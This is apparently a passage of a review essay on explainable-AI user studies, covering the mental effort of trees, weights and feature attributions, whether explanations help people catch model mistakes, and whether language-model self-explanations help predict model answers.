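The sentence takes less than half as long as the network and gives the same answer. The tree is faster still but wrong for this applicant. It matches the model on 93.8% of all combinations of incomes from 0 to 99 and debts from 0 to 49. Its value is therefore 0.938 − 4γ, compared with 1 − 9γ for the weights if the reader makes no mistakes. The two are equal when γ is about 0.012, so a reader who would give up more than about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy to save a second does better with the tree. Otherwise, the weights are better.

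People who have learned both formats face this choice between the tree and the weights. In a larger study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave 340 people a tree, weights, or a hybrid that showed one of the two at random in each case. The explanations were surrogates for neural networks that sorted wines or mushrooms into two types. For the wine hybrid, CoXAM selected the tree, although judging the weights by eye was slightly more accurate, because it estimated that the tree would take 9.1 seconds and the weights 11.1.

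People predicted the network's output correctly 79% of the time for mushrooms and 75% for wine when they could see the tree, but only 64% of the time for both when they couldn't. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. CoXAM's account of memory suggests why a tree is easy to follow but hard to remember. To use the loan tree from memory, a reader has to recall seven items: a feature, a threshold and a branch for each of two questions, and then the outcome. To use the weights, a reader has to recall only the weight for income, the weight for debt and the offset. The tree also has two income thresholds, 42 and 67, which are easy to mix up. One student in the first study made this kind of mistake with a wine threshold.

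Trees were also a poor guide to changing the network's output. For wine, people succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with trees. People with trees tended to make smaller changes, which can fall short if the tree's threshold is lower than the model's. In the loan example, the tree approves someone with a debt of 20 at an income of 42 or more, but the real model requires 50. An applicant with an income of 38 who raises it only to 42 would still be rejected.

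CoXAM reproduced people's average accuracy in the 12 prediction conditions with a correlation of 0.91 and a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For the task of changing an output, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points. The researchers had fitted CoXAM to the same people's answers, so these figures are less impressive than they look. They also didn't try to match how long people took. CoXAM plausibly explains why readers take shortcuts, but the times it uses are assumptions, not measurements of effort.

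### Adding up feature attributions

The same researchers, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), applied a similar method to feature attributions in *CoAX*. They first observed 20 students and then tested 335 people on predictions about wine, forests and incomes. Some people saw signed scores, which show whether each feature counted for or against an output, while others saw only how important each feature was.

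Nearly everyone in the first study who saw signed scores roughly added them up. For the loan applicant above, with the earlier baseline of 40 for both income and debt, each feature scores ½. Both scores favour approval, so the prediction is "approve". This takes two readings and one addition, or four seconds by CoXAM's timings.

This is so quick because the scores reveal the model's decision, since the method had to run the model on this applicant to produce them. When the next applicant has no scores, the reader has to rely on memory. CoAX, the study's computer model of a reader, looks for past cases with similar values and uses them to guess whether each feature favours approval or refusal. A reader who remembered only an approved applicant with an income of 62 and a debt of 27 would predict approval for one with an income of 60 and a debt of 35. But the model being explained refuses the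 second applicant because their income exceeds their debt by only 25.

Even so, people who had practised with either kind of score generally predicted better in tests without explanations than people who had never seen any, although the pattern varied between datasets. Unsigned scores make the explanation shorter, but readers have to work out the direction of each effect themselves. People given unsigned scores used more varied and sometimes mistaken strategies. In 22% to 35% of the test sessions with unsigned scores, the best-matching strategy ignored the scores altogether.

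For the income data, CoAX's accuracy correlated with people's accuracy at 0.988 across types of explanation and 0.952 across strategies. The Bayesian information criterion is a stricter measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better. On this measure, CoAX averaged 25.7 for signed scores, compared with 22.3 for a simple nearest-neighbour method and 21.3 for a small neural network. Bin Rawshan and colleagues mark CoAX's score as the best, but it is the worst of the three. What the students said aloud is better evidence that people add up signed scores.

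### Less effort for worse answers

An explanation is efficient if people reach the same understanding with less work, not if they simply stop sooner. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of people stopping sooner in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They asked 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about an income-prediction model and the data behind it. Ninety-four each had one of four interpretability tools, and the other 25 had an ordinary programming notebook.

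| Group | Time | Self-rated effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 19.7 minutes | 4.2 | 59% |
| Charts of an additive model | 3.9 minutes | 3.3 | 44% |
| Charts of SHAP scores | 4.6 minutes | 3.5 | 42% |
| Interactive dashboard, additive model | 3.3 minutes | 4.5 | 41% |
| Interactive tool, SHAP scores | 4.6 minutes | 4.7 | 42% |

People with tools spent about a fifth as long and scored 17 percentage points lower. Random guessing would score 40%, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct. The practitioners with tools did barely better than that, often because they chose the answer that looked most obvious on the chart. Correct answers per minute would be a poor measure of efficiency here, because someone who guessed all the answers within a minute would rank highest. By that measure, the tools would look more than three times as efficient.

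People without a tool had to spend some of their 20 minutes finding and adding their own code if they wanted explanations, so the difference in time isn't purely a difference in thought. This extra work may have helped them, since they also read more documentation and were more cautious about their answers. Kaur and colleagues describe the people with a tool as satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough.

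The static charts lowered self-rated effort, but the interactive tools did not, even though people spent no longer on them. Some people found the number of buttons and colours a burden. Time and self-rated effort can therefore move in opposite directions, and a study that records only one can be misleading. The additive model's curves, which show its actual parts, were about as demanding as the SHAP charts of an opaque model. This is slight evidence against a general difference in effort between the two kinds of explanation, though both sets of charts looked much alike.

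*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) suggests a general reason why professionals would give up so early. Across five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, it found that people engage with an explanation when the benefit outweighs the effort. People should therefore use easier explanations more, but they should also use harder ones more if enough depends on the answer. The practitioners in Kaur's experiment received a $25 gift card for finishing, whatever their score, so another 15 minutes of work would have earned them nothing extra.

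How much a person enjoys mental effort, which psychologists measure with a scale called need for cognition, may matter less than expected. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or refuse loans, with a bonus for correct decisions. People who scored high on the scale were no more accurate than the others and didn't find the task significantly easier.

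The main comparison was between having no AI, having only an AI's recommendation, and having a recommendation with one of four explanations: similar applicants, SHAP scores, an Anchors rule or counterfactuals. The counterfactual display showed three altered versions of the applicant, each with 11 attributes, and highlighted the changes. People found counterfactuals less understandable, but counterfactuals made their decisions more accurate overall and made the decisions feel easier when the AI was right.

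These findings are compatible because people rated how hard the explanation was to understand separately from how hard the decision was to make. A page with three imaginary applicants may be hard to understand, but it can still make a decision easier by showing that only a large change would reverse it. A decision may also feel easier because the reader has stopped questioning the AI. High confidence from the AI likewise led people to rely on it more and report less effort. We therefore can't tell from a low difficulty rating whether an explanation reduced the thinking a decision required or just led the reader to think less about it.

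### Separating content from length and format

To find out whether behavioural content itself takes less effort, a study must measure effort and understanding in the same people, and change the content but little else. Several studies meet the first condition.

| Study | Effort | Understanding or performance | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lage and colleagues | Time, rated difficulty | Correct use of the rules | Length, concepts, repetition |
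| Abdul and colleagues | Reading time, rated effort | Recall, estimates of changes | Number and type of charts, accuracy of the model |
| Kaur and colleagues | Time, rated effort | Questions about the model and data | Tools or the person's own code |
| Cau and Spano | Rated difficulty | Correct loan decisions, rated understanding | Kind and amount of help |

None of these studies meets the second requirement. Lage and colleagues controlled length and concepts more carefully than anyone else, but they used only one format and did not compare behavioural explanations with mechanistic ones. Cau and Spano compared four kinds of explanation, but none described the model's parts. The explanations also differed in length, since one was a rule with a few conditions and another gave 33 attribute values.

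The samples also leave out many of the people who would find explanations hardest. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who started the main COGAM study passed its chart-reading test. Comprehension tests excluded 300 people from the larger CoXAM study and 165 from the CoAX study. Researchers have good reasons to screen participants, since careless answers would obscure the results. But this means the studies measured the mental effort of fairly capable readers, and a bank can't screen its applicants in the same way.

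A better experiment could start with two sentences about the loan rule. "The model approves if income is at least 30 more than debt" describes its behaviour. "The model subtracts debt from income and approves if the result is at least 30" describes its procedure. They are similar in length and require the same arithmetic, so there is little reason to expect one to be much harder to use. If that is right, the extra effort comes from the additional quantities that a mechanism usually involves, such as the network's offset of 29 and its maximum, rather than from describing a mechanism in itself. A large model has far too many of these quantities to list, so a structural explanation as short as a behavioural one would have to leave out most of the mechanism.

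## Whether understanding behaviour helps people catch a model's mistakes

A loan officer deciding whether to overrule a loan model needs to know how likely its decision is to be wrong, and whether their own judgement would be any better. The model's decision is already on the screen, so predicting it adds nothing. An officer who can easily predict every decision may therefore still not know which ones to overrule.

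Suppose the model decides on 100 applicants, 20 of them self-employed, and we know which of the 100 would repay. The model is right about 76 of the 80 employees but only 8 of the 20 self-employed applicants, for a total of 84. An officer who knows only the threshold of 30 has no reason to overrule any particular decision, so also gets 84 right. A second officer doesn't know the threshold but knows that the model is right about only 40% of self-employed applicants. This officer reverses all 20 of those decisions and gets 12 of them right, for a total of 88. A third officer also knows the model's accuracy for self-employed applicants, and can judge 80% of applicants correctly. Using that judgement only for the self-employed gives a total of 92, but using it for everyone gives 80. As Chen and colleagues' argument about model error implies, the second and third officers could improve on the model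 only because they had information about repayment that the threshold doesn't contain.

Reversing a doubtful decision works here because there are only two options. If a model sorts photographs into ten species of bird, someone who knows that a label is wrong still has nine others to choose from.

### Telling people where a model fails

In their 2023 experiment, Cabrera and colleagues gave 225 online workers one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images into ten types of landscape, or sorting photographs of birds into ten species. Each person labelled 30 cases. A third of them worked alone, a third saw an AI's label for each case, and a third also saw a behaviour description whenever a case came from a group where the AI was weak.

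The AI's mock labels were right for 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but for only two of the five cases in one weak group and one of the five in the other. A description for reviews might read "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", and one for images might be that the model confuses two named classes 80% of the time.

| Task | Weak groups | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI | Weak groups where descriptions improved on the AI's labels alone |
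|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher (95% interval 6 to 22) | Neither |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | Neither |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher (0 to 16) | Woodpeckers |

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions can significantly improve accuracy, but comparing people who had the AI and the descriptions with people who had no AI combines the effect of the descriptions with the effect of the AI's labels. Comparing the two groups that had the AI isolates the effect of the descriptions, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task. Each group had at most 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

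The woodpecker results are the best evidence that descriptions help people catch mistakes. People who saw only the AI's labels did significantly worse on these birds than people with no AI, so the wrong labels had misled them. People who also saw the descriptions avoided most of this harm. The description was easy to act on because it named both species, so anyone who doubted the label "red-bellied" knew to consider "red-headed".

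The descriptions of reviews should have been easy to act on too. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI's label is right 20% of the time, the opposite label is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's labels for ordinary reviews and reversed them in the two groups where it was weak would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. People with descriptions got only about 70%, slightly less than the 73% they would have got by accepting every label. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. A plainer instruction, such as "choose the opposite answer for reviews like this", might have worked better.

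Descriptions added little for satellite images. People got about 90% right on their own, and those shown the AI's labels corrected its mistakes without prompting.

The more consistent pattern was in the ordinary cases, where people with descriptions seemed to rely on the AI more. The researchers had expected the gains to come from corrections in the weak groups. For ordinary reviews, seeing the AI's labels raised accuracy by about 13 points, and seeing descriptions as well raised it by about 20. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more reliable when its errors are confined to predictable groups. This is plausible, but they don't report a significant difference between the two AI groups on ordinary cases in any task. Participants' ratings of their trust in the AI didn't differ significantly either.

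Relying on the AI more was a good idea in this experiment because it was right about 95% of the ordinary cases. In a bank, it could lead to mistakes if the developers had found that the model was weak on self-employed applicants but missed that it was equally weak on recent immigrants. Loan officers might then trust the model on recent immigrants because no one had warned them otherwise.

People also seem to need practice with descriptions. The accuracy of people given descriptions rose by about 0.6 percentage points per case for reviews and 0.3 for birds, or roughly 18 and 9 points from the first case to the last. In the reviews task, they were at first no more accurate than people who had only the AI's labels. Each description also appeared beside every case it applied to, an advantage that an officer with a printed manual would lack.

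### Learning how a writing assistant works

An experiment published by Rismani and colleagues in April 2026 seems to show that people catch fewer mistakes when they know how a system works, though supporters of structural explanations might expect them to catch more. The researchers asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to use an AI assistant to write a cover letter for a customer service job in 15 to 20 minutes. Whenever a writer pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had programmed it to put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

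Half the participants first watched a video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a longer version, which also explained that a language model generates suggestions and that the system filters them before showing any to the writer. It included examples of how the suggestions would change depending on the letter so far and any instructions from the writer. The first video was meant to give people a functional mental model, and the second a structural one.

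The longer video improved people's understanding. On three questions about the assistant's inner workings, the structural group averaged about 2.4 correct answers and the functional group 1.2. But the structural group's letters contained more errors. Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, suggested 1.6 corrections per 100 words for the functional group's letters and significantly more for the structural group's, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. Rismani and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is odd for a result that contradicted their prediction, but a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.025.

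| Measure | Functional group | Structural group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.015 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were faulty | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Accepted suggestions per request | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.253 (one-sided) |
| Share of the text that the writer typed | 61% | 58% | 0.305 (one-sided) |
| Rated ease of use (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.38 | 0.022 (one-sided) |

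The first row amounts to about two faulty suggestions per 300-word letter for the functional group and three for the structural group. Both groups were fairly careful, since someone picking suggestions at random would have chosen a faulty one 40% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them or gave the assistant instructions. Two of the researchers also rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant differences.

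Rismani and colleagues suggest that the structural group may have trusted the assistant too much. The explanation may have made it seem competent, and people who found it easier to use may have checked it less. The ratings only weakly support this, because the difference in ease of use doesn't meet the stricter 0.01 threshold the researchers set to account for testing five ratings. In interviews, people in both groups said they had noticed the mistakes, and nobody described leaving one in. The researchers also suggest that the structural group may have paid more attention to the suggestions' content than to their spelling.

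There are several reasons not to read too much into the result:

- The structural video lasted 8 minutes 54 seconds and the functional one 3 minutes 58 seconds, so some people may simply have been more tired when they began to write. Five of the 24 people in the structural group failed a basic question about whether the assistant relied on AI, which everyone in the functional group answered correctly.
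- With 24 people in each group, the true difference in corrections could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations.
- A pilot with eight people pointed the other way. In the pilot, 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted were faulty, compared with 11% for the structural group.
- The functional group had 16 native English speakers and the structural group only 10. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). They don't report the same check for Grammarly's corrections.

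Neither group received a behavioural explanation that could help them catch mistakes, which is the experiment's most important limitation for the debate about such explanations. The functional video showed people which keys to press but didn't explain when the assistant tended to fail. A useful description would have been "Two in five suggestions contain a mistake, usually in the first eight words", because the researchers had instructed the language model to put most kinds of mistake there. The structural video, as the researchers describe it, also left out the step that inserted the mistakes. The experiment therefore compares instructions for use with the same instructions plus an incomplete account of the mechanism.

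Spelling mistakes are also visible on the page, so a writer can spot one without a mental model of the software. Knowing how the assistant worked could help only by prompting people to look more carefully, and the structural video gave them little reason to do so. Still, the result fits the apartment-price experiments, in which people who saw a model's coefficients corrected its worst overestimate less than people who didn't.

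### Reading too much into an explanation

People can also overrule a model when it is right. Suppose an officer reads that an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 20 would have got the loan with an income of 50, and concludes that income matters most. When the model refuses someone with an income of 90 and a debt of 65, the officer may think it has made a mistake. But income exceeds debt by 25 in both cases, so the model has treated the two applicants the same way.

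Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. They showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predicted disease risk from seven features, such as glucose and body mass index. One was a decision surface, a chart of how the prediction changed with two features while the others stayed the same. Another was feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall. The other two were a counterfactual and the model's full architecture, either a decision tree or the equation of a logistic regression.

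For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, the bar chart showed that glucose was the most important feature but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the question | Correct when it didn't |
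|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | About 27% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from the paper's regression results.)

Random guessing would give 33% in either column, so with three of the four explanations, people did worse than chance at recognising when they couldn't infer the answer. They were least likely to misread counterfactuals, but most people still gave an answer that the explanation didn't support. Many assumed that the features in a counterfactual or on a decision surface were the most important ones. With feature importance and model architecture, people who gave an unsupported answer were significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

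The two explanations that people understood best were also the ones they misread most, though clarity may not have caused the misreading. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of only 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four, so they may have been reluctant to choose it in general. They may have been less reluctant with counterfactuals because they found them harder to understand and lacking in detail.

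People over-interpret structural explanations as well as behavioural ones. The architecture was a structural explanation and contained everything about the model, yet people who saw it did poorly on both kinds of statement. Some assumed that the first question in a decision tree was about the most important feature, which isn't always true. People also misread explanations of the tree more often than those of the logistic regression, even though a tree looks simpler.

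### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand complicated things better than they do, until they have to explain them. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, which they first demonstrated with objects such as bicycles and crossbows. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for it in people trying to work out a model's general behaviour from explanations of single cases.

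The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees that used seven features to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell coloured by its Shapley score. They could load another 16 requests, or invent one and see the model's prediction for it. A moderator guided 40 participants through the study by video call, while another 107 did it alone online. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

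| Stage | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not measured | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting its output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The eight test questions were a form of forward simulation. People with a moderator got 2.85 right on average and people working alone got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Both groups had learned something, but much less than they thought. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the unmoderated group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

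Six participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest how the illusion arises. They noticed a striking case, made up a rule to remember it, and applied the rule too widely. One rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which left out the effect of other features, such as gender. Each row's colours applied only to that prediction, because in a random forest a feature's effect can depend on the other features. Some participants called the model illogical when it broke a pattern they had expected, and an officer who reacted that way might overrule a sound decision.

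The explanations caused only part of the overconfidence. People working alone rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, well above their final rating of 3.64. The explanations added about 0.4 points. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show how much the explanations improved people's predictions. It also didn't test whether overconfident people miss more of a model's mistakes, though they presumably have less reason to look for them.

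### Remedies that researchers have tested

A test with feedback is the simplest way to make people less overconfident. In Chromik and colleagues' study, writing down how the model worked significantly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only when a moderator was present, perhaps because those people spent 11 minutes on it instead of 7. Seeing their test results lowered the ratings in both groups. Most participants (85% with a moderator and 69% alone) agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. But the study had no second test, so we don't know whether their predictions improved.

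Warnings about particular cases have had some success. In the apartment-price experiments, a message that highlighted unusual apartments removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's coefficients. Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions had a similar effect for woodpeckers. The second chatbot in *Explanation Navigator* helped people recognise unsupported conclusions, which is different from recognising a wrong output.

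Training people to look for flaws has been less successful. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) describes an experiment in which people practised debugging an AI system with the help of its explanations. The researchers hoped that people would learn the system's limitations and so know when to rely on it. The training did not make people's estimates of the system's performance more accurate or lead them to rely on it more appropriately.

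Developers could instead calculate where people should rely on a model. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) presents an algorithm that searches for groups of cases where either the person or the AI is more accurate, then describes each group in words. In the loan example, it would ideally find that the third officer should follow the model for employees and overrule it for the self-employed. One of the paper's tests checked whether the algorithm could find the right groups for simulated people and a simulated AI with known strengths. For example, the AI might be good at daytime images and the person at night-time ones. Such a test can't show whether real people follow the advice.

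### Remedies that researchers have only proposed

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose preventing over-interpretation by pairing explanations, so that each covers what people are most likely to get wrong when they see only the other. A counterfactual might come with a feature attribution for the same person, so that a patient who reads that lower blood pressure would change the prediction can also see that cholesterol contributed more to it. They doubt that stating what an explanation leaves out is enough, because any explanation leaves out far too much to list.

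The second explanation should add something new without being unrelated to the first. If H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, then its information gain is

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

If the second explanation contains four facts and one of them repeats the first explanation, the gain is three. The gain would be four with no overlap, but the paper warns that people may then struggle to connect the two explanations. It suggests measuring information by number of features, length or number of new concepts, but doesn't choose one.

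It isn't obvious which explanations to pair, even to researchers who propose pairing them. In 2024, Xuan and colleagues suggested showing overall feature importance next to a counterfactual. The 2025 paper, which has three of the same authors, gives that pair as an example of a bad match because a counterfactual is about a single case and overall feature importance is about the whole model. It favours pairing the counterfactual with feature attribution, the type of explanation that misled Chromik and colleagues' participants. It leaves user studies to future work, including a comparison between pairing explanations and simply stating each one's limits.

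Cabrera and colleagues suggest descriptions that identify features associated with failure or give an alternative label. An alternative label might help the people who knew the AI was probably wrong about a review but didn't act on it.

Rismani and colleagues think designers should focus less on explaining how a system works and more on showing people the quality of each output. They suggest indicators of uncertainty and prompts to reflect, but tested neither. In their own study, the writers could have found mistakes with a simpler tool, Grammarly, which the researchers used to count the mistakes in the finished letters.

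## Whether people can predict language models from explanations

Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model that reads letters from applicants. The old model had two inputs, income and debt, so an auditor could check every combination. A letter can mention a divorce, a job offer or a sick child, and nobody can list everything in it that might affect the decision. But the bank can ask the language model why it refused an applicant and get a fluent answer in seconds.

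Such a self-explanation often contains a claim about the model's behaviour. "I refused because she has been in her job for only three months" suggests that the model would approve the same letter if it mentioned three years instead. Anyone can check this by editing the letter and running the model again. But the model writes its reasons in the same way as any other text, so they may be plausible without matching its decisions. An early test, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that whether they matched depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that people can't generally trust self-explanations.

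Checking is also harder than it was for the loan model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. If it approves a letter in six runs out of ten, even someone who understands it perfectly will mispredict four of them. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate, so the bank may be explaining a slightly different system from the one that made the decision.

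People can predict some language models without any explanation, as they did when GPT-4o ranked posts by writing quality, a single fixed task that most people already understood. The studies below test whether explanations help when the questions vary.

### The counterfactual simulation test

For language models, the usual test of an explanation is a version of counterfactual simulation:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
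2. Researchers alter the question.
3. A predictor, who may be a person or another model, sees the original question, the answer and the altered question, and predicts the model's new answer.
4. The predictor reads the explanation and predicts again.
5. Researchers ask the model the altered question and calculate how much the explanation improved the prediction.

In one case from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a language model had answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The altered question was whether the Oscars could do so after being changed to the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

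Without the explanation, a person might guess that the change removes the problem and predict "yes". The explanation gave several reasons for the original answer of "no": Oscars have a different shape and weight, they are awards and not targets, and the game would probably damage them. The reasons about shape and weight no longer apply, but the modified Oscars are still awards and bowling balls would still damage them. The explanation doesn't indicate which reasons were decisive, so it doesn't entail an answer to the altered question, and two careful readers could disagree.

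### Two points for people, far more for models

In this January 2026 study, Hong and Roth altered general-knowledge questions in seven ways. For three of these, they used follow-up questions written by three different language models. The other four methods changed an assumption (as in the Oscars example), replaced a term with a related one, changed a word such as "all" to "some", or added facts.

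Twenty-eight student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, predicted GPT-4's answers before and after reading its explanations. Two other language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1, did a similar task on a larger set of questions. The table gives averages over the seven kinds of question. The figures for the models are calculated from the paper's detailed results for GPT-4's explanations.

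| Predictor | Correct, before → after | Questions answered, before → after | Correct when it answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 people | 61% → 63% | All | 61% → 63% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% → 74% | 53% → 84% | 84% → 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% → 72% | 65% → 82% | 84% → 87% |

People's predictions were two percentage points more accurate after they saw the explanations. With about 700 predictions in each phase, the 95% interval for this gain would run from roughly −3 to 7 points if the answers were independent. No group predicted twice without explanations, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same questions again. Although accuracy barely improved, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

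Explanations raised the models' overall accuracy by 30 and 17 points, far more than people's, but part of this difference comes from the scoring. People had to choose "yes" or "no", while the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. Explanations mostly led the models to answer more often, and their accuracy when they did answer rose by only two or three points. If the models had guessed at random whenever they declined, their overall gains would have been about 15 and 9 points, which is still more than people gained.

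People's accuracy also depended on the kind of question. After they saw the explanation, it rose from 76% to 82% when the altered question added facts, but fell from 56% to 54% on the questions that GPT-3.5 wrote. When the alteration changed an assumption, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%. Both figures are below the 50% they would have got by guessing at random, so GPT-4 often failed to respond to the new assumption as they expected.

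Participants' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, and sometimes did worse when it contained a vivid detail that had no bearing on the new answer. For example, one participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and took it to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

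### What a model can show about human readers

Most of the other studies used only models as predictors, because a model can make thousands of predictions cheaply. If a model predicts better with an explanation than without it, the explanation contains information that at least one kind of reader can use. Models are therefore useful for comparing many explanations and choosing a few to test on people.

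An explanation that helps a model make predictions won't necessarily help people. A person may skim the explanation, forget it, distrust it or decide it isn't worth the effort. An explanation may also help people even if it doesn't help a model, because people and models start with different knowledge. A strong model may already be able to predict the answer without the explanation, while a person who can't might learn something from it.

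Of the researchers covered here, only Hong and Roth compared people and models on the same questions. A model's prediction matched the human one about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% if both had guessed "yes" or "no" at random. People gained most from explanations when the altered question added facts, but GPT-4.1 gained least on those questions because it already predicted most of the answers correctly without explanations. In this study, the models' results were a poor indication of how much explanations help people and where they help most.

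### Quoted evidence and written reasons

Besides asking a language model to explain itself, researchers can explain it by putting feature attributions into sentences. In June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same two researchers, compared these "verbalised" attributions with reasons that models wrote themselves.

Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The study used 1,204 question pairs, each made up of two questions about the same passage, with the second treated as the altered version of the first. GPT-5-mini predicted the models' answers, and there were no human participants. The researchers identified the influential parts of a passage by changing it piece by piece and observing how the answer changed.

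| Explanation | Gain in predictions that matched the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 10 to 17 points |
| That sentence plus its most influential word or phrase | 8 to 9 points |
| Reasons written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | About 2 points |
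| The most influential word or phrase alone | −1 to 1 points |

A plain template with a quoted sentence did much better than a fluent paraphrase, and better than the reasons models gave after answering. A bank that chose explanations for how well they read might therefore choose the wrong ones.

The step-by-step reasoning improved predictions most, but much of its benefit was not specific to the model that wrote it. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine". GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when asked for that office's founding date. The same fact would help in predicting any competent model's answer. The researchers tested this by showing GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another's answers. Reasoning by Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of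 Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points, about three quarters as much.

The source of the benefit matters a great deal to a bank that wants to know how its own model differs from a sensible loan officer, but not to someone who only wants to predict answers.

### Edits that should change the answer

A model can also write its own counterfactual explanation by editing the input so that its answer changes. Researchers can easily check whether the answer changes just by running the model on the edited text.

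Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested ten models, ranging from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). In their example, a model classifies the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. They ask the model to make the smallest edit that would turn the classification positive, and it rewrites the review to call the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. They then give it the new review to classify, and the edit has worked if the model answers "positive".

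For film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits worked 4% of the time, compared with 89% for the largest. In a second task, where the models judged whether one statement followed from another, the largest models' edits worked 89% to 94% of the time. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. A bank with a small, cheap model should therefore not rely on results from a large one.

Asking a model to name the decisive words before editing them made its edits overlap more with the words that human annotators considered important. But the edits didn't work more consistently, so the explanations were no better as a guide to the model.

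A successful edit can still be uninformative. The new film review replaced nearly every word of criticism, so we can't tell which word mattered. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text, but didn't establish that each was the smallest edit that would work. They also didn't test whether people could use the edits to predict anything else.

### The favourable case

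The strongest evidence for self-explanations comes from a larger study published in February 2026. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of its 7,000 pairs of questions came from tables of real data, rewritten as short descriptions. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, and the altered question would describe another patient who differed in one or two features, such as age.

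Five models, including some of the 18, predicted the answers. The researchers divided the gain from each explanation by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the result is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, which means people make 30% fewer mistakes with the explanation.

Self-explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The benefit varied a lot by subject, from 43% of the possible improvement for questions about diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers varied between runs. For one model, a predictor that always knew that model's most likely answer would have achieved only 78% of the possible improvement.

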